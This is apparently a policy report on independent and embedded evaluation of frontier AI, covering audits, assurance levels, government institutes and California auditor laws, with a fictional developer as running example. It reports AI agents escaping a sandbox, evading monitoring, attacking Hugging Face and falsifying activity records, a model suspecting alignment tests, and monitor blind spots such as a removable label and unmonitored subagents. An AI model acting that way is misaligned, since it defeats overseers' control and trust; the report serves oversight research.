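OpenAI's account of GPT-5.5 gives two examples of what outside testers contributed in 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute found one method of bypassing the safeguards that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. Apollo tested whether the model would deliberately do badly when a high score might delay its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers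 intend). This suspicion makes its correct answers less reassuring.

OpenAI published both findings, although neither was favourable to the model. It presents them as lessons in how to test and does not say that either changed the decision to release GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that testing by the British institute and its American counterpart led to concrete improvements in the company's systems. So outsiders have influenced tests and safeguards, but these accounts give no example of a finding that stopped a release.

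Anthropic's policy says that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably to have third parties, rather than the developers themselves, decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

### The developer's interest in a favourable result

A developer earns money by releasing a model and loses money by delaying it, which can bias its assessment even if everyone involved is honest. Alder's 22% result was over the 30% line only with the 12-point safety margin added. Somebody at Alder could argue in good faith that the company's tools have improved since the last model and that 7 points are now enough. The total would then be 29%, and Alder could release the model without further safeguards. An assessment involves dozens of such choices, and a company with a launch date will tend to be persuaded by arguments that favour release.

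#### Internal separation of duties

One reply is to separate the people who assess a model from those who profit most directly from its release. Commitment 8 of the Code does this to some extent, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines how internal auditors could provide the assurance that the commitment requires. For example, they might check whether evaluations are valid, or test the controls on access to the company's systems. The Frontier Model Forum also accepts that sufficiently independent employees could do the open-ended testing it otherwise expects of outsiders.

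Besides having a separate team, Anthropic promises to show its final, unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. It also lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, it commissions a third party to review whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

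These measures help when one team wants to release a model and another has doubts. In Alder's case, an auditor could ask why the margin had fallen from 12 points to 7. The measures help much less when the whole company needs the release, because the auditor's salary depends on the same revenue. Executives also make the final decision, so they can overrule the auditor.

#### Publication

If Alder publishes its reasoning, outsiders can challenge the 7-point margin even though they had no part in setting it, but they cannot easily challenge the omission of a test. Publication therefore exposes weak arguments better than missing evidence, and its usefulness is limited by what the rules allow a company to withhold.

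Those rules have improved at OpenAI. The contract terms it released in 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing. After the 2026 pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Under Apollo's newer terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

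OpenAI still has considerable influence over what assessors learn, so even an honest report can mislead readers if it covers only selected evidence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

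#### Penalties

Penalties change developers' incentives directly by making careless assessment expensive. Some developers support binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States. Lawsuits can add to the cost. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He also accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety.

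How well penalties work depends on their size and on the chance of discovery. Suppose Alder has an annual turnover of €1 billion and delaying the model would cost it €40 million. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would be €30 million, so the fine alone would not make the delay worthwhile, even if Alder were certain to pay it. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, the expected fine is only €7.5 million. The Commission can also restrict access to the model, which might cost Alder far more, but it would first have to discover the problem, and most of the evidence would be in Alder's own files. For the most severe harms, any penalty would come too late.

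## The case for independent evaluators checking developers from inside

Most of the evidence about whether a developer assessed its models honestly is in the developer's own files, so some researchers propose that independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The evaluators would decide for themselves whether the company's safety claims are true and publish their conclusions. The developer would still assess its own models, but nobody would have to rely only on its own account of the result.

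Publication alone can't achieve this. Suppose Alder announces that it monitors all the AI agents its staff use. Outsiders would need to know how the monitoring works to check the claim, but publishing those details would show attackers how to avoid it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that developers should often keep such details confidential, and add that interpreting them requires expertise. Financial auditors deal with a similar problem by reading a company's confidential accounts and publishing a conclusion that investors can use.

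The best evidence for letting evaluators in comes from Anthropic, where one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing a single setting removed the label. The monitoring also missed all activity by subagents, which are agents that other agents start. METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester with access only to the finished model would almost certainly have missed it, and Anthropic's engineers had missed it even though they had that knowledge.

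Three weeks' work by one evaluator cannot show how many flaws remained, or whether another internal team would have found the same ones. But METR could publish its report without Anthropic's approval, whereas an internal team would have needed the company's permission to tell anyone what it had found.

### What an audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the founding framework of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Brundage and his co-authors want private auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions,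 because a model can do harm before it is released. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

An auditor would check the company's own claims and also compare its practices with its stated policies, the law and industry best practice, so a company could not escape criticism by claiming very little. If Alder has never said anything about monitoring its internal agents, an auditor has no claim to disprove, but could still report that Alder monitors them less than other developers do.

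How much the auditor can conclude depends on access, which might extend to a model's internal workings, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The examples from Alder are only illustrations:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system. It might confirm Alder's 22% result from test records that Alder supplied.
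- AAL-2 involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The auditor might read the internal messages in which Alder's staff settled on a safety margin.
- AAL-3 would require the auditor to take even less on trust and to examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. It might collect its own records from Alder's computers instead of accepting Alder's logs.
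- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any deception serious enough to matter. It might have to establish that Alder was not secretly training another model.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally, defined as systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so any audit today depends partly on the company's good faith, and a company that tried to deceive its auditors might succeed.

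Each audit finding would also come with a list of its assumptions and would lapse when one no longer held. In the earlier example, the finding from the evaluator's June test would have expired automatically when Alder connected the model to a web browser in July.

From 1 January 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, MINT Research reports.

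### GovAI's design for embedded evaluation

Embedding evaluators is a practical way to get the access that AAL-2 requires. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research centre GovAI, set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator have to settle.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, controls on those agents, model alignment, or other areas | At least the three named areas |
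| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | All three sources, with access equal to that of employees doing similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they meet set criteria, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | At the developer's discretion, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Where continuous work isn't feasible, on a schedule and after certain events |
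| On what terms? | Access rights, security rules, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review occurred, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Where do they take serious concerns? | No set route, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government body | The senior employee and then the oversight body, with government as a later addition |

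Under the paper's access rule, a developer would have to give evaluators any further information they asked for or share its specific reason for refusing. Staff are an especially useful source because they know things nobody has written down. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

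#### The three areas to cover first

Evaluators would ask whether the monitoring of internal agents covers the activity that matters and recognises harmful behaviour, and whether somebody reviews the alarms in time. METR's pilot covered much of this. It found that simple tricks reliably fooled Anthropic's monitors, which are themselves AI models, even when the monitor had a warning about the attack. The pilot apparently did not cover how staff handled the alarms.

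Security controls and permissions limit the damage an agent can do when monitoring fails. Evaluators could test them by instructing a capable model to break out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and measuring how long the escape goes unnoticed. They could also check whether an agent can obtain passwords or computing power that its task doesn't require. There appears to be no trial of such an assessment so far, and developers may hesitate to show outsiders exactly how they contain their agents.

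To assess alignment, evaluators would examine saved copies of a model from throughout its training as well as the finished version, because a model can show a worrying tendency halfway through training and later stop showing it without having lost it. During one stage of training, for instance, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to more than 20%. Apollo Research likewise argues that third parties should assess training runs or verify what developers say about them. Evaluators would also ask a developer's researchers whether they expect their alignment methods to keep working over the next three, six and twelve months.

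Charnock and colleagues chose these areas because the risks of using AI inside a company depend heavily on that company's own systems. The areas bear mostly on loss of control, one of the Code's four mandatory risks. An evaluator who covered all three thoroughly might still know very little about whether the released model could help someone make a biological weapon. Charnock and colleagues want to extend embedded evaluation to more areas later, but their current proposal would check only part of a systemic-risk assessment.

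#### Continuous work and quarterly reports

A developer changes its internal systems all the time, so a review that ends in March may be out of date by May. Evaluators who stay with a developer can also retest a fix and start investigating an incident without first negotiating a contract. The American nuclear regulator similarly stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant.

But a permanent team is expensive, and its workload is hard to predict. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack and needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to work through, and the AI tools they used for the analysis cost roughly $400,000.

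Evaluators would report quarterly on their evidence, their uncertainties and any recommendations the developer had not yet carried out. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would state whether the removals affected their conclusions. The developer would publish a plan for responding to each report.

These terms could put a careful developer at a disadvantage. If Alder hosts evaluators and a competitor doesn't, the public will read about Alder's faults and assume the competitor has none. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this could discourage developers from volunteering for assessments. They discuss an exit clause that would let a developer stop publication, which might persuade more companies to take part. But Alder would be most likely to use the clause when the findings were worst, and Charnock and colleagues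 conclude that developers should not be able to block publication.

### From a claim to a published verdict

Apollo Research's work at OpenAI aims to find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo will assess four claims that the evidence could prove wrong, which Mowshowitz quotes: that training did not incentivise subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

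The claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use is already false on a broad reading. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox and evaded internal monitoring on their way to Hugging Face. Apollo therefore has to establish which models and months the claim covers, and what counts as an attempt, before testing it.

Apollo then has to work out what evidence would support the claim. An absence of alarms is reassuring only if the monitoring covered the activity and would have detected an attempt. Charnock and colleagues explain that a coverage figure can easily mislead. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood investigated and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the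 transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, they found techniques for falsifying the record of what an agent had done.

Suppose (these figures are invented) that Apollo finds complete records for 95% of internal activity and no attempts in them. It also stages some attempts of its own, and the monitors catch 80% of them. If a model had made one real attempt at a random moment, the chance of catching it would have been 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. The real chance is probably lower, because a model trying to avoid detection would be more likely to act in the unrecorded 5%. Apollo could not honestly report that the claim is true, only that it found no attempts in the recorded activity, that the monitors missed a fifth of its staged attempts, and that it could not assess the unrecorded activity.

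This finding would go into the later of two planned reports, which will cover internal use, evaluations and detectability. Each report will include the questions that Apollo could not assess. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that her team ran agents for two weeks with the monitoring switched off. If Apollo can't establish this independently and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

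Testing claims in this way makes it hard for an evaluator to give a vague conclusion. But somebody has to choose the claims, and the evaluation covers only those. Apollo's four claims concern subversion, so even a favourable verdict on all of them would not show whether OpenAI follows its own release procedures.

### What developers promised and what they had delivered by December

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving an external team desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessors, with continuing access and the right to publish. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. At the end of the month, six companies including Google and Meta signed a White House accord pledging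 to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reported. An auditor could meet that description without working inside the company.

#### Anthropic

By mid-October Anthropic had largely done what it promised with one evaluator, METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment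 risks.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, part of Accenture, although an open letter from evaluators opposes using assessors that have other significant business with the developer, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

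#### OpenAI

OpenAI's arrangements of 16 November are narrower. Besides Apollo's, there are three:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run, it sets its own priorities. A further assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope.
- Transluce, a non-profit lab, will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz notes that it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally. Both sides intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027.
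- Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the principles behind these arrangements, with protocols on scope, a secure place to work, disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI first agrees a scope with each assessor, then grants the access that the scope requires. This is sensible for a specific experiment but a poor way to find problems that nobody thought of when agreeing the scope, and an employee's access has no such limit.

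Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Staff may also be reluctant to talk. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

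The most serious criticism is probably Mowshowitz's, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had presented embedded evaluators as a way to verify this. OpenAI has started some useful research with capable outsiders, but by December it had not delivered the employee-like access that Altman had promised.

#### The AI Office

On 27 November the AI Office invited experts to submit proposals for a January 2027 online workshop on embedded evaluations. The European Commission defines the term as giving qualified independent evaluators extended, employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documentation so they can assess systemic risks. It asks what qualifications these evaluators need, whether a regulator should grade them, how long they should stay, and on what grounds a provider may redact or delay a report.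 It also asks which systemic risks suit the method and which systems it would probably not assess adequately.

The call does not require providers to host evaluators. But if the AI Office later decides that embedded evaluation is part of the "state of the art" in Article 55 for some risks, a provider that refuses it will have to do more to justify refusing.

### Whether an embedded evaluator takes over the assessment

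In 2025 OpenAI described third-party assessments as ways to confirm its safety claims or provide additional evidence for them. On this description, the developer assesses its model and an outsider checks the result. Some embedded evaluators already do more. METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, and at OpenAI it looks for failures that the company's tests may have missed. Both activities produce new evidence, and the Anthropic assessments also provide an independent judgement.

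An embedded evaluator is still far from taking over the provider's risk assessment, because it normally covers only some of the risks, and the Code leaves the provider to decide whether the risks are acceptable.

Another reason to keep the two roles separate is that an evaluator cannot independently check its own work. If Alder closed its monitoring team because METR was on site and did the job better, METR would both design the monitoring and report on whether it works. The case for embedded evaluators therefore depends on the developer continuing to do its own assessment. The stronger proposal in Anthropic's policy, that third parties should decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, is compatible with this because the developer would still have to make those arguments.

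### What happens if the developer ignores a finding

METR's report on the March pilot describes no formal procedure for what happens if Anthropic declines to fix a flaw. Anthropic acted quickly, but voluntarily, on some of the serious findings. To make inaction harder, Charnock and colleagues propose that each developer name a senior employee accountable for the response. If that person did too little, the evaluators could go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

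Such a body can make a difference if it has the power to delay a release and is willing to use it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's governance, quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, that it had formally asked for a delay twice and met no pushback. Little is known about when or why this happened, and the account does not link either delay to an outside evaluator.

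Suppose an embedded evaluator at Alder reports that executives cut the safety margin from 12 points to 7 without new evidence, and Alder releases the model anyway. If the evaluator meets the Code's definition of independence and the report forms part of the model's evaluation, Alder would probably have to send it to the AI Office. In the earlier calculation, Alder had a one-in-four chance of discovery and an expected fine of €7.5 million. If the report makes both discovery and the maximum fine certain, the expected fine rises to €30 million. That is still less than the €40 million Alder would lose by delaying, so the fine alone would not change its decision. The threat of losing access to the EU market might.

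Outside the EU, an evaluator may have little leverage beyond publicity. METR, for example, cannot order Anthropic to do anything. According to UA.News, Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom American regulators station in large banks, but those examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its practices. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators eventually to be able to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body. This would help only if that body had the expertise to understand the finding and the legal power to act on it.

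## The case for public authorities assessing models or licensing those who do

An embedded evaluator who finds a serious flaw can publish it but cannot make the developer fix it. A public authority could order a fix if the law gave it that power. Some lawmakers and researchers therefore want public bodies to assess the most serious risks themselves, or to license the private organisations that do. Existing schemes do not go this far. The British and American governments test unreleased models, but only when developers agree, and California now regulates AI auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one.

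### Who sets the pass mark

In the fictional Alder case, the company chose the 30% success rate above which a model needs extra safeguards. Patients at a hospital that criminals might attack using Alder-1 had no say in that number. An independent evaluator can establish whether Alder's 22% result is accurate, but has no better claim than Alder to decide how much danger those patients should accept. In a democracy, people who answer to voters normally make that kind of decision.

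Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said that industry cannot simply "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. A private auditor would answer that complaint. The argument from legitimacy goes further, because even an honest auditor needs a standard for passing a model, and somebody has to choose it. But this argument supports public standards more strongly than public testing, since Alder could hire a private company to test its model against a standard set by the state.

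The case for the state also doing the testing is stronger when most of the harm would fall on outsiders. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, cites nine case studies of auditing in other industries. Public bodies, or private ones they appointed, tended to be more involved where the risk was high and the information sensitive. These cases show what governments usually do but don't show that it works better, and according to the same research, too much public involvement can make testing less efficient.

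### What only a government knows or can demand

Some assessments depend on information that the state keeps secret. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, working out how a model could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about specific attack methods and the groups that might use them. Thurnherr and colleagues add that private companies can hardly develop tests from classified material at scale, and have no access to the most sensitive material. But they warn against exaggerating the need for classified information. Testing whether a model can help with failed laboratory experiments, for example, requires expert biologists but no security clearance.

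Secrecy also makes a result harder to use. If a government tester reports a much higher success rate than Alder found but cannot say how it got the figure, even Alder's own specialists cannot tell which result to trust. Ignoring the warning would be reckless, but nobody outside the government can check it.

Private evaluators need a developer's permission to test its model, which gives them a reason to avoid offending the developer. An authority with legal powers could demand the model and the records, and order a shutdown. The European Commission already has the power to evaluate models itself. However, this argument supports legal powers rather than the use of public employees, since a government institute that tests only by agreement also depends on the developer's goodwill.

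### Capacity, speed and political control

Much of the expertise in testing AI is in private companies, which can usually hire faster than governments and pay more. Even supervising auditors costs money, and the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the state's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an early version of its auditor scheme. But the private sector is short of expertise too. One draft of California's 2025 AI safety law would have delayed compulsory audits until 2030 so that the audit industry could grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Governments can also hire outside experts for particular tests. Within about a year, the UK institute had built what it called one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams.

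Speed is a problem for any outside tester. The UK institute planned to spend one or two weeks on light, automated checks, including the report, and several weeks on the deepest assessments. Private evaluators working under the Code may need four weeks, so government testing is not obviously slower. Government does take longer to make rules. California passed its auditor laws in September 2026, and even on an accelerated timetable its criteria for the leading auditors are not due until May 2027. Lawmakers can reduce this delay by writing the powers into law and leaving the technical standards to an agency that can revise them.

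The objection about political control is harder to answer, and events in Washington in 2026 strengthened it. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as head of the US testing centre after four days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A developer in dispute with the administration might reasonably fear that officials would use a test result to punish it, and a developer in favour might expect leniency.

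A statute can help protect a testing body from political pressure by giving it a guaranteed budget, a director whom politicians cannot easily dismiss, and a duty to publish. The US centre has no permanent legal standing. Spreading the testing among several private organisations is another safeguard, because no single official then controls every result. Officials who can revoke a tester's licence can still put pressure on it, so the grounds for revocation have to be specific.

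### How the British and American institutes test

#### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute began building its evaluation team in November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, and took its present name in February 2025. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, and tests before release by agreement with the developer. It chooses systems likely to match or surpass the best available. Its tests cover areas such as chemical and biological misuse, cyber-attacks, autonomous behaviour and the strength of safeguards. It gives its findings to the developer, which decides how to respond. It also publishes some results, which in its first year covered four language models from major companies.

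In that first year the institute considered the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. Testers could not be sure they would uncover everything a model could do, and the institute did not know how far quick tests could replace thorough ones.

Outside testing has since become far more common, and the Code now normally requires it of signatories. But some of the scientific difficulties remain, and one has become more pressing because GPT-5.5 showed signs of detecting that it was being tested. Lawmakers have partly avoided the problem by certifying the testers instead of the models. A government can judge whether an organisation is competent and independent long before anyone can guarantee that a model is safe. California's new law, for example, provides for the state to recognise expert auditors and to announce that this does not endorse any AI system.

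#### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, which they renegotiated, so the five largest American developers now take part.

Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from across the government may join the evaluations, some of which can take place in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. It announced the number but not the results, and it describes the product improvements that follow from its work as "voluntary". If CAISI found that Alder-1 was dangerous, it could tell Alder and the rest of the government, but Alder could still release the model.

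An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a programme for cyber risks. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a secret benchmark and a voluntary testing framework, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The benchmark determines which systems count as "covered frontier models", a term from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

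Under Trump's executive order on AI oversight, the government can receive such a model up to 30 days early, under conditions that protect its confidentiality. Developers and officials jointly choose third parties to preview it for risks to critical infrastructure, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*. However, Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that the order expressly creates no compulsory licensing or preclearance. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) adds that the order does not specify how the government might obtain a model if the developer declines to take part.

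The White House finalised the framework in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but had still not published it by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, but when the framework is secret too, voters can't judge whether the government is testing for the right things or setting the right threshold. The programme therefore draws on the government's secret knowledge but offers little of the public accountability that is supposed to justify government testing.

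### Dividing the work between governments, contractors and companies

A government can do part of the assessment work and leave the rest to others. Thurnherr and colleagues describe four ways to develop a test: a public institute does it alone, the institute works with hired experts, a funder gives grants to independent organisations, or AI companies do it themselves. Their paper is mainly about who designs the tests, but they note that whoever runs or interprets a test often needs to know how it was made.

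They would start by asking who is capable of developing a particular test. This depends on:

- how rare the necessary knowledge is, both of the risk and of testing methods
- whether the work requires classified information
- how much access to the model it requires
- what it costs.

They would then choose among the capable organisations according to speed, independence and how easily a public body could detect a bad test. They would favour the fastest organisation for urgent risks, and one with no stake in a good result for risks that would mostly harm outsiders. If a company is the only candidate with the right skills, its conflict of interest matters less when others can check its work.

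These criteria lead to different recommendations for different risks. The paper recommends that a public institute itself test whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because the test could require classified information and deep access to the model. For studies of whether a model helps people use public information about such weapons, it recommends funding several outside groups and possibly requiring companies to develop some tests that others can verify. It recommends the same for cyber-attack tests that use a model's ordinary interface.

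Under this approach, private specialists could design the mock hospital network in the Alder case, and a public body would check their work. The government would step in if the scenario depended on secret intelligence about a hostile state's methods. That seems a better use of scarce public experts than having them repeat every test. It does not settle who sets the 30% line, though, because an organisation can be good at designing a test without having the authority to decide what score is acceptable.

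The paper also recommends accrediting evaluators and suggests that public bodies negotiate access to models for them. Evaluators would then have less need to please developers, and the government would learn whether evaluations covered the right risks.

### California's laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors of AI systems. AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" audit in California to be on a state register from 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' summary of the signed law (*AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary status, called independent verification organisation, for auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks.

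A covered audit checks the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It might check whether Alder follows a safety framework that California requires it to publish. A test that only measures how often Alder-1 can break into a network may not count as a covered audit, so an evaluator might be able to run it without registering.

California's registered AI auditors must state in their reports what they examined, what they found, how the company should fix any faults, and what they could not establish. They may not check their own earlier work, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). If they break the rules, the state can remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general.

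To become a verification organisation, an auditor must show the state how it proposes to test and that it has suitable staff. The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) uses almost the same wording as the Code on freedom from operational and management dependence. Unlike the Code, it also explicitly allows a verification organisation to accept a reasonable market fee from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

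SB 813 gave the state until 2028 to write its criteria. Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought this forward to 1 May 2027 and set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for the register, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

#### No duty to be audited

SB 813 does not require anyone to hire a verification organisation or undergo a covered audit in order to develop or operate an AI system, despite headlines about California "requiring" audits. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework. A stricter California law signed the same month requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports.

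SB 53, the existing law on frontier models, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). A verification organisation could check those documents, but SB 813 lets the developer decide whether to request this.

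#### What an audit does for liability

Under SB 813, if someone sues a developer over harm that its AI caused, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to follow such a standard does not by itself make the developer liable.

If criminals used Alder-1 to shut down a hospital and the hospital sued, Alder could point to its audit as evidence that it had been careful. The hospital could reply that the audit took place before Alder gave the model a web browser, or that Alder had ignored the audit's recommendations. According to Mondaq's account of the laws, the exact meaning of the phrase is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That is probably right for a good audit, but a bad one could well hurt the company that commissioned it.

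A summary of the bill as introduced, in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, describes approved private bodies that would certify AI systems, with possible protection from liability for the developers. That protection would have given developers a strong reason to be audited, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The signed version reduces both incentives.

### What the governor's experts recommended

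Newsom's order also convened a group of four experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on AI alignment and the design of regulation. Their recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, would turn the voluntary scheme into something much closer to licensing.

California would set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers would have to show that they can shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also license verification organisations and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or technical skill, according to CalMatters'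 *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

The group asks the state only to consider having officials, rather than AI companies, assign evaluations to auditors, but this is the most important idea for delegation. Alder would still pay for its audit but could no longer drop an auditor whose last report it disliked. This would do more for the auditor's independence than a conflict-of-interest rule, because the developer would no longer control the auditor's future work. Officials would have that control instead, and the worry about political pressure would return unless they assigned the work by lot or by published criteria.

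Compulsory audits can also become a formality. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan thinks that strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show. Both may be right, since the quality of a compulsory audit depends on how much the law requires. Requiring Alder to "undergo an audit" would achieve little if the auditor could comply by reading Alder's own summary.

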